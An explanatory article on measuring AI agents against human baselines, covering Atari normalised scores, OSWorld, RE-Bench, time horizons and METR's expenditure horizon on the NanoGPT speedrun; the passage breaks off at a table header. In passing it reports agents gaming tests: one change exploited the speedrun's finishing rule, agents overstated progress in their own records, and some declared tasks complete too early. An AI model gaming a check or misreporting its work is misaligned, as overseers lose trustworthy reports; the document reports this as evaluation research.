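# Comparing AI agents with people: human-normalised success rates and human-equivalent time horizons

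## What is compared when an AI agent is measured against a person

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programmer's command line, that takes many steps towards a goal. Evaluators usually describe how capable an agent is by comparing it with people, in two main ways. They express the agent's success as a share of human performance on the same tasks, or they state how long a person would need for the tasks that the agent can do. Both figures are easy to misread because they depend on which tasks the evaluators chose, which people they tested and what they counted as success.

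### The parts of a test

A model needs software to act. This software, called the scaffold and often also called a harness, gives the model its tools, runs its loop of actions and feeds the result of each action back to it. A test of an agent therefore tests the scaffold and the model together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. The scaffold can account for much of the result. In the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the reported scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a set of software repairs range from 23.2% with one scaffold to 38.8% with another. The spread for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 is only about four percentage points, and some of that may come from the difference between the two models.

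A task has defined inputs and a criterion for success. In most tests, a program checks the result (automatic scoring). A careful check is based on what the agent has done rather than what it reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the attempt passes only if the reservation exists in the database.

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the criterion. Evaluators run several attempts because the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. If an agent passes 75% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has only a 42% chance of passing three times in a row, but a 98% chance of passing at least once in three. An average over many tasks also hides how much the success rate varies between tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives an example in its regularly updated page *Task-Completion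 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had an overall success rate near one half on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, but it always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks, and baseliners are the people evaluators pay to attempt them. Evaluators disagree about whom to hire. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, instead uses the best attempt by specialists, at least two per task, under the same limits on time and computing power. An agent could meet one of these standards and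 fall far short of the other, so "human level" means little unless the evaluator says which people it refers to. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI system's.

### Why evaluators bring people in

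A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The resulting percentage is hard to interpret alone, because 60% could refer to tasks that almost every professional completes or to tasks that most of them fail. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They add that benchmark builders often pick tasks on which current models do badly compared with people, which biases the comparison. Scores can also rise quickly. Anthropic reports that the best scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software faults, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. Once models pass nearly every task, a benchmark can no longer separate a good model from a better one, and the next benchmark starts again from a low percentage that cannot be compared with scores on the old one.

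Human performance gives a fixed point for judging AI agents. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that machine learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system, working alone, beats a human baseline. Measuring tasks by the time they take a person also puts different tasks on one scale. Kwa and colleagues' tasks include picking out a script from four file names, which takes a person about three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes about eight hours. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of task, but notes that some simple puzzles about space and physical objects take people moments and still defeat AI systems, while AI systems quickly do other jobs that would take people extremely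 long.

### One repair, four comparisons

An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. A web shop's program adds the delivery charge twice when a customer changes address at the checkout. The task is to find and repair the fault. Software tests check each attempt, which passes if the checkout total is correct and the rest of the program still works.

Ten baseliners, all good programmers who have never seen this program, try the repair once each, and eight pass. The agent makes ten attempts and passes six. Dividing one rate by the other gives a human-normalised score, in which the human baseline equals 100%:

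agent's success rate ÷ human success rate = 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%.

The result depends as much on the people as on the agent. If only five of the ten baseliners had passed, the same six successes would have given the agent a human-normalised success rate of 120%, and it could have been reported in headlines as better than human.

Human time can instead serve as a scale of difficulty. The baseliners who passed needed about two hours, so the repair counts as a two-hour task. Suppose the agent also attempts other repairs in the same program, and passes nine in ten of those that take a person twenty minutes but only two in ten of those that take eight hours. Since it passes two-hour repairs more often than not, its success rate falls below one half somewhere between two and eight hours. Evaluators fit a curve to the results and call the human time at which the success rate crosses one half the agent's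 50% time horizon.

Next, a developer who maintains the shop's program receives ten pairs of unlabelled repairs, with one repair in each pair by the agent and the other by a professional. She judges whether she could use each repair as delivered (holistic scoring) and which of the two she would rather have. She rates the agent's repair at least as good as the professional's in two of the ten pairs. Four of the agent's repairs do not work at all. Four others pass the tests but correct the total only on the checkout page, so the second charge still appears on the invoice, which the tests do not cover.

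Automatic scoring can also wrongly record a failure. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that would have left the customer better off, but the scoring program counted this as a failure.

The shop could also ask how much human help the agent needs to produce ten repairs that are all fit for use. The developer watches the agent work, and each time she corrects, redirects, unblocks or takes over from it counts as an intervention. She intervenes twelve times over the ten repairs and spends fifteen minutes each time, or eighteen minutes per repair. That is 85% less than the two hours a baseliner takes. But the developer knows the program and would have repaired the fault herself in twenty minutes, so the agent saves her only two minutes per repair. A gap of this size between newcomers and insiders is realistic. Kwa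 and colleagues found that, on a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

The same agent thus reaches 75% of the human success rate, handles most two-hour repairs, matches a professional one time in five and saves an experienced developer almost nothing. One of these figures can also improve without the others. If a better scaffold raised the agent to eight passes in ten, but it still patched the checkout page and left the invoice wrong, its human-normalised score would reach 100% and the developer's verdict would not change. Fewer interventions would not guarantee a proportionate saving, because the remaining failures are likely to be more complex and to need more human work each, as METR (2026) warns in a note on the limits of its method.

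Kulveit and colleagues object to the habit of testing agents alone. They argue that it steers developers towards systems that replace people, and that evaluators should measure how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without one. They would keep solo tests as an inexpensive first screening, because these measure something different. The results differ in the web shop, where the agent fails four times in ten when it works alone, but every repair is usable when the developer works with it. Whether pairing them is worthwhile depends on what she would otherwise have produced in her eighteen minutes.

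### Human time, running time and unattended time

Announcements about agents often include a length of time, and readers can easily confuse three kinds. Human time is how long a skilled person takes, or is estimated to take, to complete a task. Running time is how long the agent takes. Unattended time is how long the agent can work before a person has to step in. For the checkout fault, human time is two hours. If the agent takes twelve minutes and the developer supervising it intervenes 1.2 times per repair, its unattended stretches average between five and six minutes.

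METR's 2026 note describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. Because the labour must be serial, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could share them out and finish in an hour. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent works alone for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up.

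Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, worked unattended before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Around the same time, METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. The two results are compatible because METR's figure measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, under test conditions with no user to consult and no real consequences. Anthropic's figure also depends on users' habits, and a faster model can shorten it by doing the same work sooner.

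A long running time can even be a symptom of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was. The agent asked the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that repeated errors can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty.

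By late 2026 some running times were far longer. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Anthropic had its model Claude Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system, with more than 1,000 agents writing, testing and reviewing code over eight days. Eight days is how long the whole group ran, not how long human programmers would need to build the same system or the longest that any one agent worked without help.

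### Whether the test measures the right thing

All these comparisons depend on construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a measurement captures what people take it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into the ability of interest, the tasks that stand in for it, the scoring rule and the claim based on the score. For a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the ability is multi-step reasoning, the tasks are short word problems, and the scoring rule requires an exact match with the answer. A high score supports the claim "this model can reason" only if the connections between these parts are sound. In the paper's review of 445 language model benchmarks, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

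The web shop's 75% does not mean that the agent can do three quarters of a programmer's job. The scoring rule is weak, because four repairs passed the tests but left the invoice wrong. The task is narrow, because programmers also decide what to build, talk to customers and maintain code for years. Dividing by the human success rate fixes neither problem, since the baseliners had the same task and the same tests.

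The people who set the baseline also differ from the people the claim is about. The baseliners were low-context workers, meaning skilled people new to the project, while the job is normally done by someone who knows the program well. METR makes this distinction for its own results, advising readers to think of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelance contractor could complete in two hours, not what an experienced team member could.

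## Scores as a share of human performance: Atari games and OSWorld

The human-normalised score became standard in video game research years before language models could act as agents. The Arcade Learning Environment, which appeared in 2013, lets a program play more than 60 games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The games suited researchers because they vary widely and because commercial designers had made them for people, so no researcher could have shaped them to favour a method. The programs that played them were neural networks that learned by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that raised the score. Evaluators still compare agents with people in much the same way and face several of the same difficulties, although today's agents have little in common with those programs.

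### A games tester as the yardstick

Averaging raw scores over several games would make no sense. The highest possible score in Pong is 21 points, while the record in Asterix is a million. Researchers therefore put every game on a common scale:

human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score).

The random score is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. An agent that does no better than this gets 0%, and one that matches the human baseline gets 100%.

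The human scores came from a professional games tester. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used them in 2015 to judge DQN, a program that learned only from the screen image and the score. DQN reached a level comparable to the tester's across 49 games, using the same learning method and settings for all of them. Later papers reused the baseline, and "human level" on Atari came to mean matching these scores. But a professional tester may not be an expert at any particular game, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the same baseline as a beginner's.

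Two games show how much a human-normalised score depends on the human tester. The table combines the list of random, tester and record scores with the results that *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports for Agent57, a later DeepMind program.

| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Agent57 | Agent57 on the tester's scale | Agent57 on the record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
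| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | 992,341 | 50,200% | 1.1% |
| Skiing | −16,268 | −4,337 | −3,272 | −4,203 | 101% | 93% |

In Video Pinball, the human tester beat random play by only 1,947 points. Agent57 beat it by 976,620, about 502 times as much, which gives a normalised score of 50,200%. Dividing by such a small number also makes the result unstable. If random play had scored 500 points higher, Agent57's normalised score would have been about 67,500% with no change in how it played. Even its raw score of 992,341 may reflect the software more than the agent. Toromanoff and colleagues found a fault in the Atari emulator that subtracts a million points when the score in certain games, including Video Pinball, reaches a million.

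Scores in Skiing are negative because they count the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate, so subtracting the random-play score is essential. Dividing Agent57's raw score by the tester's (−4,203 ÷ −4,337) would give 97% and make Agent57 look worse, although it was faster. With the random-play score subtracted from both, the calculation is 12,065 ÷ 11,931, or 101%. The tester came so close to the best possible run that nobody could score more than 109%.

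Agent57 passed the human tester in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames of practice, but needed 78 billion to pass the tester in Skiing, where it scored 101%. At 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play.

### Averages over 57 games

When Badia and colleagues published their Agent57 results, MuZero, also from DeepMind, was the strongest program by the usual averages. Over 57 games, its mean score was 5,662% of the tester's level and its median 2,382%, compared with 4,766% and 1,933% for Agent57. But Agent57 was the first program to beat the tester in all 57 games, while MuZero had beaten the tester in only 51.

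A few very high scores can raise a mean considerably. MuZero scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, which alone adds 482 percentage points to its average over 57 games. The median is less sensitive to such scores, but it does not reflect how badly a program does in its weakest games. MuZero played Venture no better than at random, and its median would have been the same if it had nearly matched the human tester in that game.

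Badia and colleagues therefore also limited each game's score to between 0% and 100% before taking the mean. Agent57 got 100% on this measure and MuZero 90%. The cap rewards competence across all the games, which was the purpose of testing on so many. But it discards any performance above the tester's level, so the measure can't show further progress once a program gets 100%. It also makes the tester's level more important, because a program gets full marks in a game for matching even a weak human score.

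### World records in place of the tester

Toromanoff and colleagues questioned that level in 2019, about seven months before Agent57 appeared. They collected world records for 58 games and put them into the usual formula. The median record was 4,400%, so in a typical game the record holder was 44 times as far above random play as the tester. Rainbow, a leading program of the time that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of about 200%, which looked superhuman against the tester but was far below the median record.

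They then replaced the tester's score with the human record, so that 100% meant the best score any person had registered. Rainbow's median fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in two games. They also tested it under stricter rules, which included sometimes repeating the program's last action so that it could not memorise a sequence. Under these rules, Rainbow's median was 2.6%, and it beat the record in one game. Their own improved program reached 3.1% with no time limit.

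Researchers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes, while record holders often played for hours, but this difference explains little of the gap. Lifting the limit raised Rainbow's median only from 2.6% to 2.8%. Extra time helps in games where the program never loses, because its score keeps growing, but in most games the program was far behind for other reasons. In Bank Heist, for example, it spent its time collecting a bonus that kept reappearing.

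The record scale is also biased, against programs, because a record is the best game anyone has registered, while Toromanoff and colleagues average the program's score over 100 consecutive games. Few people would score near 100% on it. The record scale compares a program with the best human players, while the tester's scale compares it with someone who has had moderate practice. Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the tester's scores might understate what people can do, and described them as a standard of reasonable performance. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) supplies records for all 57 games and argues that programs at the time, *Agent57* included, were far from superhuman.

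### OSWorld: people and agents at the same computer

Agents that operate a computer look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, as a person would. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks for these agents on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system. The tasks involve programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP, and 101 tasks need more than one program. A typical task is to colour the background of an image green without changing the object in front. One of the longest is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

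Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building OSWorld. They took most tasks from forums, tutorials and other real sources, prepared the files and open windows for each one, and wrote a program to check the final state of the computer. Thirty tasks are impossible, for instance because the software lacks the requested feature. An agent passes these by saying that they can't be done.

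For the human baseline, Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students with basic computer skills who had seen neither the tasks nor the software before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task, though a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. The best AI model, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, completed 12.24%.

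| Type of task | Students | GPT-4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0% | 20.8% |
| Office documents | 71.8% | 3.6% |
| Web, email and video | 70.5% | 25.6% |
| Programming and image editing | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| Several programs together | 73.3% | 3.0% |
| All tasks | 72.4% | 12.2% |

GPT-4's success rate of 12.24% is 17% of the human rate of 72.36%. Unlike the Atari formula, this ratio doesn't subtract the score of an agent with no skill. An agent that declared every task impossible would pass the 30 impossible ones, or 8.1% of the benchmark. Subtracting 8.1 points from both rates lowers GPT-4's share of human performance from 17% to about 6%. The correction makes little difference for strong agents, but it removes more than half of GPT-4's 2024 score.

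Scores then rose quickly. At the time of a 2025 study of agents' speed, the best agent with public runs completed 41.4% of tasks. Later reported scores on OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 revision of the benchmark, ranged from 78.7% to 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026). In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading system, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%, which is 125% of the students' rate. An agent that passed every task would score 138% on this scale.

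### What one pass rate divided by another hides

Agents and people may fail different tasks. Suppose an agent passes 86 tasks in 100 and people pass 72. The agent may pass every task that people pass and 14 more, or it may fail 14 that people pass and pass all 28 that people fail. Its human-normalised score is 119% in both cases, but an office that handed over all its work would lose nothing in the first case and nearly a fifth of the tasks its staff could do in the second. The pattern of failures differed greatly in the 2024 results. The students passed between 70% and 75% of tasks in each of the five types, while GPT-4 passed between 3% and 27%.

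People with more experience could also score higher than the students' 72%. The students were new to the software, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, expects that many of the longest times came from students learning an unfamiliar program such as GIMP. Experience of the work also helps people interpret the instructions. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether some instructions were clear, and found that familiarity with the usual standards for slides, images or code made an instruction seem less ambiguous. Someone who prepares presentations every week would probably guess better than a computer science student what "align the first textbox" means when several text boxes form a group.

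The reviewers also judged about 10% of the tasks to have errors serious enough to make them invalid, after one inspected every task and the other checked a random sample. Some checks are too strict. In one task, the user wants a hire car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the check accepts only bookings from noon to noon, which the instruction does not mention. Other checks are too lenient. In another task, a user whose spreadsheet is at 260% zoom wants to zoom out a little, and an agent passes even if it shrinks the page to an unreadable 10%.

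Faults that make tasks impossible lower both pass rates but may not change their ratio. If ten tasks in a hundred are impossible, removing them raises the people's rate from 72% to 80% and the agent's from 86% to 96%, and the agent still scores 119% of the human rate. The error no longer cancels out when the agent and the people take different versions of the test. The July 2025 revision changed most of the instructions and checking programs, and by the time of Epoch AI's review the OSWorld team had altered another 10% of the instructions. Yet Aggarwal and colleagues, like others, compare 2026 scores with the students' rate from 2024. If repairs made those ten tasks passable, and the students would have done as well on them as on the rest, the students' rate on the new version would be 80%, and the agent's 86% would be 108% of the human rate instead of 119%. Agents would still be ahead, and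 clearly ahead with a pass rate of 90%, but the size of the lead is uncertain.

About 10% of the tasks also depend on live websites, so they can become easier, harder or impossible when a site changes.

Finally, an agent can pass without doing what the students did. Epoch AI found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and that in another 30% short programs can replace much of the clicking. For example, a person would normally work in the spreadsheet to fill every blank cell in a table with the value above it, while an agent can write a few lines of Python. This is a fair way to pass, because the user gets the same table. But a higher score may then come from better programming, so it is weaker evidence that the agent could handle software it can operate only through the screen. Removing the agent's tool for running code does not fully rule out programming,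 because the agent can still open a terminal on the screen. Epoch AI saw agents install programming packages this way.

### Extra steps and extra time

A pass rate also gives the same credit to an agent that takes half a minute and one that takes half an hour. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) works out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks and compares them with the recorded runs of 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times that minimum. After a penalty for extra steps, the best agent's 41.4% success rate became an efficiency score of 15.6%.

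The steps were also slow. One agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic skills under 30 seconds. In the two agents timed closely, calls to large models to plan the next step and to review or choose between actions took up between 76% and 96% of the time. Each call included the history of the run so far, so late steps took longer than early ones.

Much of this delay had disappeared by September 2026. Aggarwal and colleagues timed agents on 50 OSWorld tasks, all on the same type of virtual machine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, scored 90.8% and averaged 89.5 seconds per task. On its highest setting, it got the best score, 91.6%, but took 127 seconds and cost $0.71 per task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash matched that score in about the same time for $0.11 per task. The students' median time was 112 seconds, so the fastest strong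 agents now work at about the speed of a person new to the software.

The comparison is rough. The 112 seconds is a median over all the original tasks, while the agents' times are means over a selection of 50, and a few long tasks raise a mean more than a median. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks so that agents' scores on them would match their scores on the larger set. They did not consider human results, so people might find these tasks easier or harder than the rest. The agents' scores also include partial credit for unfinished tasks, while Xie and colleagues recorded only whether a student completed the task correctly.

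In the same experiments, changing the scaffold moved one model from below the students' 72% to above it. On its low setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 61.8% with a simple scaffold and 75.6% with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming. Codex also nearly doubled the time per task, from 74 to 145 seconds, and on higher settings the model scored lower with Codex than with the simple scaffold.

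Because little room remains above 90%, the benchmark's makers have moved to longer tasks. The 108 tasks on Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. On 52 of these tasks selected by Aggarwal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra on its highest setting scored 76.9% in about 21 minutes per task. This score is the average share of checkpoints the agent satisfied, not the share of tasks it finished. Epoch AI's chart counts only tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The difference matters on tasks this long because someone has to find and complete whatever the agent missed.

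### Reporting the people behind the baseline

Readers can judge a human baseline only if its makers describe it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report recruitment and conditions, and to give a reason if they summarise the human results with a different statistic from the model's. If the agent's figure is a mean, developers would need to give such a reason for comparing it with Atari's human records, which are single best games, or with OSWorld's median human time. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement.

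In practice, reporting falls short of this standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with it. All three included several of the recommended details about their tests, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Research that uses people to judge AI-written text has the same problem. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of papers from 2023 to 2025, found that researchers often left out important information about their human evaluations, even though any mention counted as reporting it. It recommends a minimum of 20 items to report, and argues that crucial details such as recruitment take little space.

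In their section on human performance on OSWorld, Xie and colleagues give the participants' field of study, their inexperience with the software and their times. They don't say how many students took part or whether they were paid, which would help readers interpret the 72% human success rate. Epoch AI assumes that the students failed tasks because of a mixture of unclear instructions, invalid tasks and low motivation on the harder ones. If low motivation caused many of the failures, a bonus for each correct task might have raised the human rate, and agents would have passed it later than they did.

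## Equal time and equal money: RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun

The Atari and OSWorld comparisons set one score for people against one score for the agent. On open-ended work, such as making a program faster, the result depends on how long the person or agent works, and an agent can be ahead of a person after two hours but far behind after a week. METR has compared people and agents on such work over the same number of hours, using the 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, and at the same cost, using a 2026 measure called the expenditure horizon.

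### Machine learning problems with a time limit

RE-Bench has seven machine learning research problems. Each starts with working code, and the task is to improve its result as much as possible by running experiments and using limited computing power well. One problem involves writing fast low-level programs for graphics chips.

METR puts the results on a common scale, as the Atari researchers did, but with different fixed points. The starting code scores 0, and a reference solution that an expert developed over much more than eight hours scores 1. Experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), so an agent that scores 0.64 matches the average expert over that time.

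The human data come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 people with professional experience in machine learning. METR recruited them from its staff's contacts, its job applicants and graduate students, and matched them to problems in their own field. They are a stronger baseline than OSWorld's students, who were new to the software. Kwa and colleagues note that the participants could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

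### Ahead at two hours, behind at thirty-two

In the 2024 results, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but only half as high when both had 32 hours, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025). Weaker models were already well behind at eight hours. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, did about as well in that time as an expert at the 24th percentile.

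*PaperBench* (2025), a test in which agents and people try to reproduce the results of AI research papers, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1 wrote a lot of code at the start, but its score mostly stopped rising after the first hour. People had low scores in the first hours, perhaps because they were still taking in the paper, and overtook o1 after 24 hours.

The experts' two-hour scores on RE-Bench may understate what they could have done, because METR asked them to reach both a good score within two hours and the best possible score by eight. METR acknowledges that this may have lowered their scores at both points.

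### The best of several short runs

The 32-hour human result is the best of four eight-hour attempts, each by a different expert. METR split the agents' time into even shorter runs. DeepSeek-V3 ran for 30 minutes at a time, so its two-hour score was the best of four runs and its eight-hour score was the best of 16.

Suppose an agent works in half-hour runs. In one run out of five it finds a good idea and scores 0.6, and in the others it scores 0. A single run averages 0.12. Four runs fit into two hours, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%, so the best score averages 0.35, nearly three times as high. That average rises to 0.58 for eight hours (16 runs) and 0.60 for 32 hours (64 runs). The score climbs quickly and then levels off because no run builds on an earlier one. An early lead followed by a plateau can therefore come partly from how evaluators divide the time.

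Taking the best run also requires an easy and reliable way to tell which run is best. Agents in RE-Bench can check their score as they work, but much research has no such check. When models can score well by guessing, the best of many runs is also likely to be a lucky one. METR left one of the seven problems out of its DeepSeek-V3 test because models often did well on it by guessing good numbers.

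### RE-Bench since 2024

Models have since overtaken the eight-hour baseline. For METR's measurements of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues made each problem pass-or-fail and set the pass mark at the average score of experts who had spent seven to nine hours on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a page based on METR's published run logs, gives average pass rates of 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. An agent that passes has reached the experts' eight-hour average but might not beat people who had 32 hours.

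Newer tests still use time limits. In *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), agents had eight hours per task to speed up the software that trains and runs AI models. GPT-6 Astra made it more than 10% faster on 16 of 20 tasks, and took 3 hours and 36 minutes on average. The gains are measured against the starting code, so they do not show what an engineer would have achieved in the same time. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were also warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were getting harder to measure.

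### From hours to dollars

An agent and a person given equal time can run up very different costs. In one hour, an agent may run dozens of experiments on expensive chips while a person thinks about a single idea. Server speed also affects the result. METR found that DeepSeek-V3 could do more within the time limit when the company hosting it returned text faster.

METR (2026) therefore proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. It counts human labour, the fees for using the model and the cost of experiments in dollars. In a companion note on measures of ability, METR (2026) defines it as the largest budget x at which the agent's score is at least as high as the person's:

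expenditure horizon = sup{x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)},

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach by spending x.

Suppose a person makes a program 1% faster for every $1,000 of work. Suppose also that an agent makes quick progress at first and then slows down, so it needs four times the money to double its gain.

| Budget | Gain from the person | Gain from the agent |
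|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.25% | 1% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 4% | 4% |
| $9,000 | 9% | 6% |

The expenditure horizon is $4,000. The agent achieves more than a person on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. But a company that can use both saves the most by stopping the agent at $1,000. The first $1,000 spent on the agent buys a 2% gain that would cost $2,000 from a person, which saves $1,000. The next $3,000 buys another two percentage points, which a person could supply for $2,000, so the saving has disappeared by $4,000. METR considers this saving a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value than the horizon, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

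A second $1,000 run of the agent would add less than the first, so two runs would not gain the company 4%. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, and the first run leaves fewer of them to find.

The measure has two built-in limits. If the agent does better than the person at every budget, the curves never cross and there is no finite horizon. In its companion note, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score when this happens. If the two curves rise at similar rates, a small error in either one can move the crossing point a long way.

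### What a 1% speed-up costs a person

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an earlier note, METR (2026) explains that such contests suit the comparison because the task resembles real AI research, the record history roughly shows how much effort people have put in, and agents can compete under similar conditions. Developers elsewhere have widely adopted Muon, a training method invented for the speedrun.

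To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements that totalled 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, which gave about 10 hours for each 1%. On the six records, the contributors' figures were 1.58 times as high as the model's, so METR scaled the model's overall estimate up to about 16 hours. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, typical of a junior AI researcher, each 1% cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

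The two methods are not fully independent, because METR used the interviews to correct the model's estimates. Six records is also a very small sample. METR's 95% interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, which would put the cost of a 1% speed-up between about $1,600 and $3,900. The model's estimate for a single record could also be far off. One contributor remembered spending 40 hours on reading and experiments for a fairly small change that the model put at about seven hours.

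METR thinks its figure is probably too low, since it leaves out outside research and general thinking. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion. Spread over his 18 records, that would add 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contributors reported. METR also left out computing costs, but these matter less. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 across all their records, or about $300 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of labour.

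### What $10,000 of agent work bought

METR then had agents built on six models start from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 chips for experiments. Those experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The scaffold encouraged the agents to continue, because they often declare a task complete before trying very hard.

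Without such encouragement, agents with equal budgets can spend very different amounts. *RSIGym* (2026) had agents try to improve a small language model for up to $500 per run. One agent used only 6.5% of its budget and another used 83.3%. The agent that spent the most did not get the best overall result, and doubling the budget for two of the agents gave mixed results.

The agents' own records overstated their progress on the speedrun. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look faster by chance. METR repeated the measurement at least 40 times for every apparent improvement. In these repeated runs, the gains of the agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with horizons of $0. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1% and Claude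 Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300. At METR's estimated rate of $2,500 for each 1% gain, a person would gain 1.3% for that money, the same as the agent. For the full $10,000, the person would gain 4%, more than twice as much as the agent. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone have made little difference to the speedrun.

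Cheaper experiments would not raise Claude Opus 4.8's horizon much. The agent gained 1.5% in total, and a person would achieve the same gain for $3,750. Even if the agent ran for free, its horizon could not exceed $3,750 unless it found more improvements.

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, which exploited the contest's rule for finishing without making training more efficient. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent had found by timing the steps of its own training runs, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". If only the acceptable changes count, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about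 0.5%, and their horizons are at most $2,250 and $1,250 respectively.

### How firm the horizons are

METR recalculated the two best horizons with a lower and a higher cost for human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
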